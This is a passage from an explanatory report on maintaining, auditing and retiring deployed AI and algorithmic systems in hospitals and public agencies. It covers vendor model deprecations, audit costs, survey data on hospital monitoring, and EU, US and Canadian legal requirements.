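The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long repair can take after a system is retired. From 2013 to 2019, the tax administration used a risk algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Frimpong reports that officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, often demanding tens of thousands of euros, and that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The algorithm was only partly responsible, because officials made and enforced the demands. In 2021, two years after the system was last used, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to every falsely accused family, which is consistent with the 2021 figure if the remaining families were paid later.

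Wong and Rieder argue in *When Algorithms Fail* (2025) that reversing decisions and paying compensation may not be enough. They want those responsible to admit the harm, apologise and give assurances that it won't recur. Their argument is moral, but admitting the harm also has a practical use, because people can't ask for an error to be corrected if they don't know about it.

A public account also helps the next buyer. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime prediction product, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another company later acquired some of Geolitica's technology and still maintains versions of it, according to Johnson and colleagues.

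Much less is known about how withdrawn systems affect the organisations that used them. Frimpong gives the example of Amazon, which abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations, but no independent account describes whether this changed how they judged applicants afterwards. Claims about lasting habits and lost skills therefore rest mostly on general research on automation, with little direct evidence from retired AI systems.

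### When the vendor withdraws the system

Providers of hosted language models set end dates that their customers have to meet. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and retired it 61 days later, on 30 November, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to the model now fail. A retirement immediately breaks any tool that still depends on the old model, whereas a silent version change can go unnoticed for months.

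Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In a 2024 version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models. It now promises at least 60 days, and its five announcements in 2026 that set an end date gave 60 to 62 days. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5.1, from 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, end on the same day as the original, so an institution needs to keep those examples if it wants to repeat the training.

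Sixty days is short notice for an institution that decides by committee. If a hospital's AI committee meets every three months, the whole period can fall between two meetings. The notice may also not reach the hospital. Anthropic emails customers who use its own interface, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. A hospital that bought a note-writing tool from a vendor may not learn of the retirement unless the vendor tells it.

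Public agencies can have even less time to compare the old model with the new one. Microsoft gives customers of its government cloud at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but may shorten the notice if the model has security or compliance problems. It typically offers only one version of a model at a time on government clouds, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives.

Anthropic doesn't expect to retire the recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5 before 28 September 2027. A customer who switched on Sonnet 4.5's last day can therefore expect about ten months before having to switch again. An institution that builds on hosted models should expect to repeat its acceptance tests roughly once a year, and should have the test cases and staff time ready.

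A supplier that fails may give no notice. On 20 March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot for students and parents. AllHere, the company that built it, furloughed most of its staff on 14 June, and the district switched the chatbot off the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024), the district had paid about $3 million under a five-year contract worth up to $6 million. An official said the district had no inkling of trouble before that day. On 18 June, AllHere's customers in a Maryland county learned that their service would end too, according to the AI Incident Database.

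The district managed the switch-off quite well. The information behind the chatbot stayed available on the district's platform, where users could reach it through menus and links. But LAist reported that AllHere had also supplied the people who supervised the chatbot's conversations, and that the district removed the chatbot because those people could no longer supervise it. The district couldn't have kept the chatbot running safely, because the same company supplied both its software and its human oversight.

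The students' data were a harder problem. A former AllHere engineer said the chatbot had shared personal information with other companies unnecessarily, and that district officials hadn't answered a warning about it. An official said such conduct would breach the contract. But a contract gives little protection once the other party has hardly any staff or money. Keierleber (2024) reported in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools’ failed $6M AI chatbot* that AllHere was in bankruptcy court in September 2024, seeking to sell its remaining assets. Prosecutors charged its founder with fraud in November 2024, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

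If the fraud charge is true, a routine check of the company's accounts might not have warned the district. Other precautions don't depend on the supplier's honesty. A deployer can send the supplier as little personal data as possible, keep its own copies of logs and records, and train some of its own staff to supervise the system. Morley and colleagues advise that the plan for removing a failing system should also take effect whenever technical support ends, including when the supplier goes out of business.

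### Approval that expires

When a provider sets an end date for a system, its customers must test a replacement or go without one. A sunset clause deliberately creates similar pressure by ending approval on a set date unless the system passes a new validation. Morley and colleagues suggest such clauses for systems that keep learning from new data, if nobody can find a way to monitor their performance. The licence would be short, and the system would then return to the validation stage, which includes tests on data from other patients and observation in real clinical settings. The same reasoning applies to a model that never changes, because changes in its patients and data feeds can still affect its performance.

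A sunset clause retires a system on a set date unless someone makes the case for keeping it. This prevents a neglected system from running on because nobody has made the case for stopping it. The main drawback is that a hospital can lose a useful system because nobody had time to renew it.

Suppose ten hospitals use the deterioration score. At each of nine, it helps staff prevent eight deteriorations a month. At the tenth, it has failed unnoticed, and nurses who wait for its pages miss four patients a month whom they would otherwise have helped. A sunset clause that stops the tenth hospital's score a year earlier helps 48 patients (4 × 12). But if three of the other hospitals miss the deadline and each goes two months without the score, 48 deteriorations occur that it would have helped prevent (3 × 2 × 8). With these invented numbers, the clause does more good than harm only if fewer than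 three of the nine hospitals miss the deadline.

A very short licence would make missed deadlines more likely. A small hospital needs more than six months to collect enough cases for a precise calibration curve, so a three-month licence would expire before the hospital had half of them. Too much pressure to renew may also lead staff who fear losing a tool to approve it without a proper test.

Sunset clauses make the most sense for systems that nobody monitors and that have a workable fallback. For a small hospital, an approval of about a year would leave time to collect the evidence. Work on the renewal should start several months before the deadline, and a senior doctor could have the power to grant one short extension if the analyst is ill or the data are late. A second extension without new evidence would make the approval permanent. When an approval lapses, staff should switch the score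 off during the day, after preparing the paper charts and telling the night shift.

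## What does this work cost, and which institutions can do it?

A hospital that renews a system's approval every year has to pay for a new evaluation each time. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours over eight to ten months, according to KFF Health News.

The audits reported in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) took 344 hours in total. They tested two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, one from the records company Epic and one from Stanford. Doctors use such estimates to decide whom to ask about their wishes for future care. The team ran separate audits in primary care, on cancer wards and on general wards, which took 145, 88 and 111 hours, an average of about 115.

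The team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care). It used their answers as outcome labels so that it did not have to wait for deaths.

| Work | Hours, all three audits |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing data | 143 |
| Organising chocolates for doctors who were asked for labels | 48 |
| Asking doctors for labels | 47 |
| Calculating how many patients were needed | 45 |
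| Answering and recording the answers | 29 |
| Surveying the people who would decide on the models | 24 |
| Ethics approval, extracting predictions, presenting results | 16 |

The itemised hours add up to 352, slightly more than the published totals. Doctors spent 21 hours answering, and the team spent more than twice as long on the chocolates. The response was good, with 70 of 79 doctors replying in primary care.

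Stanford's audits took 344 hours for five combinations of model and setting, or about 69 hours each. At that rate, a hospital with 30 combinations would need about 2,060 hours for a first round of audits. Dividing the average audit of 115 hours between two models gives a lower figure of 1,725 hours a year for 30 models, or about one full-time post, but this is probably too low for a first round. If every model needed its own audit of average length, the total would be 3,450 hours, or two posts. Repeat audits should take less time, because about a third of Stanford's hours went on redrafting code and slides. Without that work, 30 combinations would take about 1,340 hours. All these figures cover one check a year and exclude daily monitoring and repairs.

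On the cancer wards, the audit found that Epic's model flagged only 2 of 22 Hispanic patients with race recorded as "other" whom doctors considered at risk, and none of the 13 men among them. Average accuracy would have hidden this. Lu and colleagues think the model underestimated these patients' risk, but they can't rule out that the doctors overestimated it.

### Costs beyond the audit

Routine monitoring can take very little time once the tools exist. The Mayo Clinic team's twice-weekly checks of its palliative care model add up to 9 to 17 hours a year if nothing is wrong, though the team first spent six months building the application.

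Finding a fault also creates work for other people. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, describe a case at UW Health in Wisconsin, which uses an AI tool to draft notes from consultations. After the template changed, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the documentation fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed because they tracked the tool on dashboards and reviewed it weekly. They then had to redesign the template, retrain some users and change the introduction for new users.

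Supporting users can take a whole team. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report in *Paying for clinical AI* that one academic health system offered a similar tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. Ten people handled installation, training, support and troubleshooting. If all ten worked on it full-time for $100,000 a year each, the team would cost $1 million a year, or about $420 per clinician. An institution that runs models on its own servers also has to buy those servers. In one case that Natarajan and colleagues cite, the servers cost more than $200,000, and staff salaries exceeded $100,000 a year.

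Budgets can easily leave out the time staff spend acting on a system's output. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumes that a planned system for flagging cancer patients likely to need urgent care would require a quarter of a nurse's post to sort alerts and advise patients. No hospital had deployed the system, but the estimate is based partly on published data in which 52% of similar alerts took less than five minutes and another 36% took five to ten. Checking AI-written notes also takes time. Wang and Wang cite an analysis of 200 consultations at UCI Health in California in which clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to the drafts, about nine per consultation, but nobody measured how long the edits took.

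Published estimates of savings from AI often omit its costs. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the system and 57% the cost of running it. They also describe a more complete example from three Taiwanese hospitals, where a language model that drafts nurses' handover notes saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month, with AI operating costs of $1,871 to $2,464 a month.

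A hospital can use those saved hours to fund maintenance only if it reduces overtime, treats more patients for additional income or leaves a vacancy unfilled. If 300 nurses each save three hours a month, the hospital gains 900 hours of nursing time, but no nurse's post becomes free and the hospital still has to pay the analyst's salary.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

The most detailed national figures come from an annual survey of American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after launch, and 58% had done so for all or most of them.

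The rates differ greatly between types of hospital. The table's last column appears to count only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, since its values are consistent with the overall rate of 58%.

| Hospital | Uses predictive AI | Monitors its models, among users |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
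| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |

Independent hospitals have the lowest monitoring rate, but only 37% of them use predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. Among hospitals that use it, 62% of independent hospitals and 38% of those in larger systems don't report monitoring most of their models. That is about 23% of all independent hospitals and 33% of all hospitals in larger systems, so unmonitored models are also common in organisations that could probably afford to monitor them. The high monitoring rate among for-profit hospitals may reflect the policies of a few large chains, because a chain that monitors centrally can raise the figure for all its hospitals.

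These figures probably overstate how much monitoring takes place, because hospitals reported on themselves and a single check after launch counted as monitoring. Another 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models, which leaves only about 3% who said it monitored none. When a technology chief doesn't know, a clinical department may be doing the monitoring, or nobody may be.

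Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and similar characteristics, but they couldn't correct for differences in how diligent the hospitals were. If 30% of the AI-using hospitals that didn't respond monitored most of their models, the true national figure would be about 44% instead of 58%.

The figures also depend on which hospitals count as users. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey but also included hospitals whose models weren't connected to their records. It found that 53% monitored all or most models after launch. A third neither checked most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after launch.

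Differences in counting also explain most of the gap between two sets of figures for 2023. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports a finding by Nong and colleagues (2025) that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73%, but they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Their figures fall to 63% and 44% when they count only hospitals that had tested all or most of them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* uses the same stricter count and gets nearly the same result, 62.6% and 45%. Nong and colleagues therefore probably used it too. None of these figures measures monitoring, because the survey didn't ask about it until 2024.

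Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, was much more pessimistic. KFF Health News quotes him as doubting that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Both his view and the survey could be right, because a hospital might count a yearly review of a vendor's accuracy report as monitoring, while a regulator would expect much more.

### More systems to monitor

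Hospitals have adopted much more AI since the 2024 survey. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share with generative AI connected to their records nearly doubled in a year, from about 32% to 61%. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) also included questions about monitoring both predictive and generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues analysed adoption and suppliers, not monitoring.

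The average hospital with any listed use of AI had about nine different uses. If each use needed one audit a year, at 45 to 115 hours per audit, the work would take roughly 400 to 1,000 hours a year, or between a quarter and three fifths of a full-time post. A large hospital can absorb that, but a hospital with 20 beds may not employ anyone who can do the work, and it can't easily hire a qualified person for a quarter of a post.

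Generative AI is also spreading to hospitals that have little experience with monitoring. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after adjustment for size, ownership and other factors, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant. In 2024, 40% of hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 39% of those that didn't. This suggests that monitoring capacity did not determine which hospitals adopted it first, although the hospitals that monitored were more likely to be planning to adopt it the following year (39% against 18%).

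### Staff in public agencies

The survey covers only hospitals, but its results for government-owned hospitals give some indication of how well public bodies monitor AI. Fewer than half of the government-owned hospitals that used predictive AI monitored most of it. They may still monitor it better than a benefits office would, because hospitals already employ people who work with clinical data every day.

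Audits of individual systems, such as New York's MyCity portal and the Italian algorithm for teachers' transfers, point to a shortage of technical staff. Two troubled projects can't show how common such shortages are, but they suggest that an agency can spend heavily on a system and still have nobody who can judge it. New York spent at least $100 million on MyCity, and 1% of that would have paid ten analysts $100,000 each for a year.

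### Building capacity or buying it from the vendor

An institution can build its own monitoring team, leave the work to the vendor or share it with others. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a common in-house arrangement in which a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model. The clinician might notice that an alert comes too late to be useful, and the IT specialist might notice that a data feed has stopped. IHI also advises institutions to spend more effort on riskier systems. A model that schedules appointments might need one check a year, while a sepsis alert might need one a month.

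IHI judges that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Unless the hospital assigns one of them to read the monthly report, each can assume that another has read it.

The vendor knows the model best and can compare results from many hospitals, so it will often be the first to see that a new version performs badly everywhere. But it earns money when customers renew, so it has a reason to choose flattering measures and to blame poor results on the hospital's data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.63 in an outside test, far below what the company had advertised. Vendors don't always hide bad results, though. Employees of the vendor helped write the report that disclosed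 the fall to 35% at UW Health.

A hospital that relies on its vendor for monitoring therefore needs to be able to check the vendor's work. Besides notice of new versions and the return of patient data, the contract should secure:

- **Every past prediction, with its date and model version.** Epic's model scored Stanford's patients daily, but the auditors couldn't retrieve old scores and had to use those from a single day in each setting.
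- **Results for the hospital's own patients**, with the definition of each measure and separate figures for important groups.
- **A deadline for investigating faults**, and a rule on who pays for the repair.
- **Notice of changes in price or billing unit.** Natarajan and colleagues describe a note-writing product that costs $0.25 per session. An outpatient visit counts as one session, but an inpatient stay may count as several.
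- **Limits on the vendor's use of patient data.** A low price can be poor value if the vendor also gets the right to train commercial products on the hospital's records.
- **The right to bring in an outside tester** and give that person the data.

Small hospitals have little power to negotiate such terms alone, but they could ask for them jointly or adopt a contract that a larger hospital has negotiated. Someone at the hospital still has to read the vendor's reports. A clinician with a few hours a month could compare the reported number of alerts with the hospital's own log and ask about any difference.

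### Sharing the work between institutions

Hospitals save the most time by sharing work that is the same everywhere. In the average Stanford audit, developing code and presentations took 40 of the 115 hours. If ten hospitals shared that work equally, each would spend 4 hours on it, and its audit would take 79 hours, almost a third less. The other 75 hours include local work such as obtaining labels and extracting data, which sharing code doesn't reduce.

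Hospitals can also share staff. A hospital with five models would need about 375 hours of auditing a year, at 75 hours per audit, so four or five such hospitals could employ one analyst between them. That analyst would see whether a fault at one hospital had appeared at the others.

PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running AI on medical images, is a working example of shared tools. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its installation at six Canadian hospitals and universities. The platform fetches new images from a hospital's archive, runs the chosen models on the hospital's own computers and displays the results in a viewer. It records the inputs, output and model version for each run, and lets doctors rate the result.

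The shared software makes some common checks much easier. Different versions of a programming library had changed some models' results, so each model now comes with ten test examinations. A hospital runs these first to confirm that it gets the same predictions as the developers. A central review of the models also found missing files and a fact sheet that named the wrong type of image. Without the platform, each hospital would have had to find these faults itself.

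The logs are also useful in daily operation. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 attempts to run a model in June and July 2026 failed. The logs showed that all 92 failed because the examination didn't contain the required type of image, so staff could rule out a faulty model without investigating each case.

Each site still has to do much of the work itself. It has to connect the platform to its own archive and network, and it needs graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Kadoury and colleagues found these daily operations harder than the work on the models. Feedback from doctors was also hard to get. Over 13 weeks in Montreal, they rated 14.9% of the returned reports, and 78% of those ratings were positive. The 78% isn't an accuracy rate, because doctors looked more often at results that were flagged or that they disagreed with.

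PACS-AI does not yet prove that shared monitoring works. Only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it routinely on current patients, while the other four sites mainly analyse past images. These are research centres with technical staff, so their experience may not apply to a small hospital without them. The platform's developers wrote the account, and it gives figures for use and feedback but not for staff time saved. A research grant supported the work, so a hospital that wants to depend on the platform should ask who will maintain it when the grant ends.

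Hospitals can instead use commercial platforms to monitor medical imaging AI. Kadoury and colleagues list products from Aidoc, CARPL.ai and Blackford that run and monitor models from several vendors. A platform company has less reason than a model's developer to protect that model, but it still earns money from hospitals that keep using AI. The hospital also comes to depend on another supplier.

### How much of the monitoring AI can do

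AI can do a large part of the technical work. In the Stanford audits, calculating sample sizes, extracting predictions and analysing data took about 190 of the 344 hours. If AI did nine tenths of that work, the total would fall to about 170 hours. PACS-AI already includes instructions that let an AI agent prepare a new model for the platform, and a person reviews the result.

Language models could also reduce the time doctors spend labelling outcomes. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to read a record and decide whether the patient deteriorated. Labelling 400 patients a month would take 33 hours. If a language model labelled all 400 and the doctor checked a random 40, the doctor's work would take a little over three hours. The computing cost can be small, especially if the hospital combines requests. In one study that Natarajan and colleagues cite, putting 50 questions about clinical records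 into a single request cut costs up to 17-fold.

Some of the remaining work depends on local knowledge. The Stanford data contained hundreds of visits on a single day for two primary care providers. An AI system could easily have flagged these as unusual, but clinicians who knew the practice were needed to judge that they were probably database errors. Also, only employees with special permission could access some of the data. An institution could give an AI agent that permission, but would then have another system to monitor.

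Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist and one of the auditors, was sceptical about using models to monitor models. "How many more people are we going to need?" he asked in the KFF Health News article. Cheaper analysis weakens his objection for the technical work, but detecting more problems can create more work for the people who fix them. If AI monitored 30 models and found six real problems a month, and each took clinicians and IT staff ten hours to resolve, the hospital would need 720 hours a year for repairs alone. UW Health's dashboards could show the fall in accuracy, but people still had to agree on a new template and teach their colleagues to use it.

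## What do laws and standards require after deployment?

A hospital may have a legal duty to monitor its models even if it can't spare the staff. As of December 2026, this depends mainly on where the hospital is and who runs it. American veterans' hospitals already have this duty, but most private American hospitals don't. European hospitals won't have it until 2028, because the EU has postponed the strictest of these laws.

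### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including software that helps decide who gets public benefits. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The duties for the stand-alone group were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A benefits agency therefore has until December 2027 to prepare, and a hospital whose deterioration score counts as a high-risk medical device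 has until August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties under that article. A deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, manage the input data, monitor the system in operation and assign competent people to oversee it. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

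After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform first the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the text that Blue Note Logic reproduces. A deployer that can't reach the vendor takes over the vendor's reporting duty, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows. If a vendor collapses, as AllHere did, a European customer could have to write the official report itself.

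Six months of logs may be too little to trace the people a fault has affected. If the hypothetical hospital's halved scores went unnoticed for ten months, a hospital that kept only the minimum could not list the patients affected in the first four. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, but the deployer has to judge whether it does. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

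Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act bind the provider, which is usually the vendor. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system throughout its life and to collect performance data, some of it from deployers. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights laws, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths. The deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident,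 so a fault can still go unnoticed for weeks or months before they start.

A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly, although the original text also set a final date of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital that buys a score in 2027 and never changes it could therefore stay outside the Act for years. But an unchanged model can still get worse, and an owner who wants to avoid the new duties has a reason to put off a major update.

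### Government agencies in the United States and Canada

American federal agencies have had to monitor their riskier AI systems since April 2026. The requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21. It applies to executive departments and independent regulators but not to national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its risk rules.

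Those rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes tools that estimate patients' risks, decide on benefits or detect fraud. Before launch, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
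- the quality of the data and the possible effects on the public
- the direct costs and expected savings
- a schedule for reassessing the system, including after major changes
- comments from a reviewer in the agency who didn't help develop it
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

After launch, the agency must have monitoring that can detect changes in the system, its data or its context. It must also train operators, take feedback and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

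An agency can avoid some of these duties in three ways. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, but OMB sets no maximum length, and Hackney's pilot lasted about four years. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and must renew the waiver every year. Finally, an official can determine in writing that a system isn't high-impact after all.

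Agencies have used this last option. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that around the April deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August, the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. The memorandum itself lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. Both positions can be right if a person makes the real decision, but that is hard to verify from outside. Agencies also differ widely in how they apply the label. According to FedScoop, 59% of systems at Veterans Affairs are classified as high-impact,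 compared with under 1% at the Department of Health and Human Services.

The duty to stop had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, although its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop published its account.

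AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* compiles what 41 agencies reported about their systems:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

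Only 40 of the 445 high-impact systems (9%) had established monitoring. This figure understates compliance, because the 445 include systems not yet in use. The data also seem to predate some of the April updates, in which Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems and said it complied. But even if all 215 of that department's high-impact systems were among the 318 with no statement on monitoring, 103 systems at other agencies would remain. The entries are the agencies' own descriptions, and an agency may monitor a system without having filled in the field.

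If an agency ignores the rules, OMB can raise the matter in its periodic reviews. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an unmonitored system can't sue under it. It also excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. Much of the harm from MiDAS and Robodebt came from a fixed averaging rule, so the memorandum might not cover a federal system built the same way.

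Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers rule-based systems. It binds federal departments and has applied to new systems since April 2020. Before launch, a department must complete and publish an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. It must also set up a process to monitor outcomes on a schedule. At the two highest levels, it needs a contingency plan or a backup system in case the automated one is unavailable. This is close to requiring a fallback before launch, but the department doesn't have to show that staff have practised using it. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, decides what happens to a department that doesn't comply.

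### Medical devices and hospitals in the United States

Most American rules for medical AI bind the manufacturer. A manufacturer that changes a device significantly may have to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a requirement poorly suited to models that need regular retraining. The FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, which it approves together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

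The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The vendor of the deterioration score might propose to retrain the model once a year with the same inputs. It would release the new version only if the AUROC fell by no more than 0.01 and the calibration slope stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. The vendor could release a version that passed to hospitals without a new application. If the FDA had approved the score only for adults, the vendor would still need a new application to extend it to children.

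The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. These plans are optional, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. Few manufacturers used the plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, about 28, reported a plan.

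Such a plan also doesn't require the hospital to do anything. A new version can pass the vendor's tests and still conflict with a correction the hospital has made itself, as in the earlier example of the halved scores.

Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of registered AI tools have a surveillance plan, a figure they take from another review, most likely the 2024 paper *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* by Muralidharan and colleagues. That paper examined the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices and found that 9.0% included a prospective study for surveillance after launch. The figure therefore measures how often the summaries mention such a study. A manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it there, and the figure doesn't cover monitoring by hospitals. It is good evidence that buyers can rarely learn from these summaries how anyone will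 check a device after the sale.

The law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report harm from medical devices after they are sold. Manufacturers have 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. These rules apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices, and some prediction tools in hospital records software are not.

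These reports contain little information about drift. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for other devices that reached the market by the same route. AI devices may be safer, but staff may also fail to connect harm with the software. A risk score that is too low is harder to notice than a stopped infusion pump, because staff see only a patient getting worse.

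*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of event reports on these devices and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The database also doesn't record whether a model's training data represented the patients it now serves, although unrepresentative data is one of the main risks. The paper therefore recommends looking for ways to monitor these devices without depending on reports of individual events.

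Private hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits thousands of American healthcare organisations. In September 2025 it published recommendations on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, including local governance, staff training, ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. This guidance is the closest document to the daily work of a hospital that buys a deterioration score, but hospitals can ignore it without penalty.

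### Bank models

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and they have managed the risks of their models under official guidance for longer than hospitals have. In April 2011, American regulators issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, though people still often cite SR 11-7 as the standard.

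The approach has three main parts:

- **An inventory.** The bank keeps a list of the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to understand the risks of each one and of all of them together. A hospital with such a list could see that one faulty laboratory feed affects four models.
- **Validation.** Experts examine a model's design, data and results, normally before its first use. The Federal Reserve describes the critical analysis behind this as "effective challenge". The people who do it need expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes.
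- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank compares predictions with outcomes and checks whether its products, customers or markets have changed. If performance falls outside set limits, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

The same principles apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank, or an outside expert it hires, still has to understand the model's design and monitor its results.

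A large bank can learn more from such checks than a small hospital can, because it has many more cases. If a model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 260 default, the excess is almost certainly not due to chance, provided that loans default independently. Predicting a default also doesn't usually prevent it, although the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

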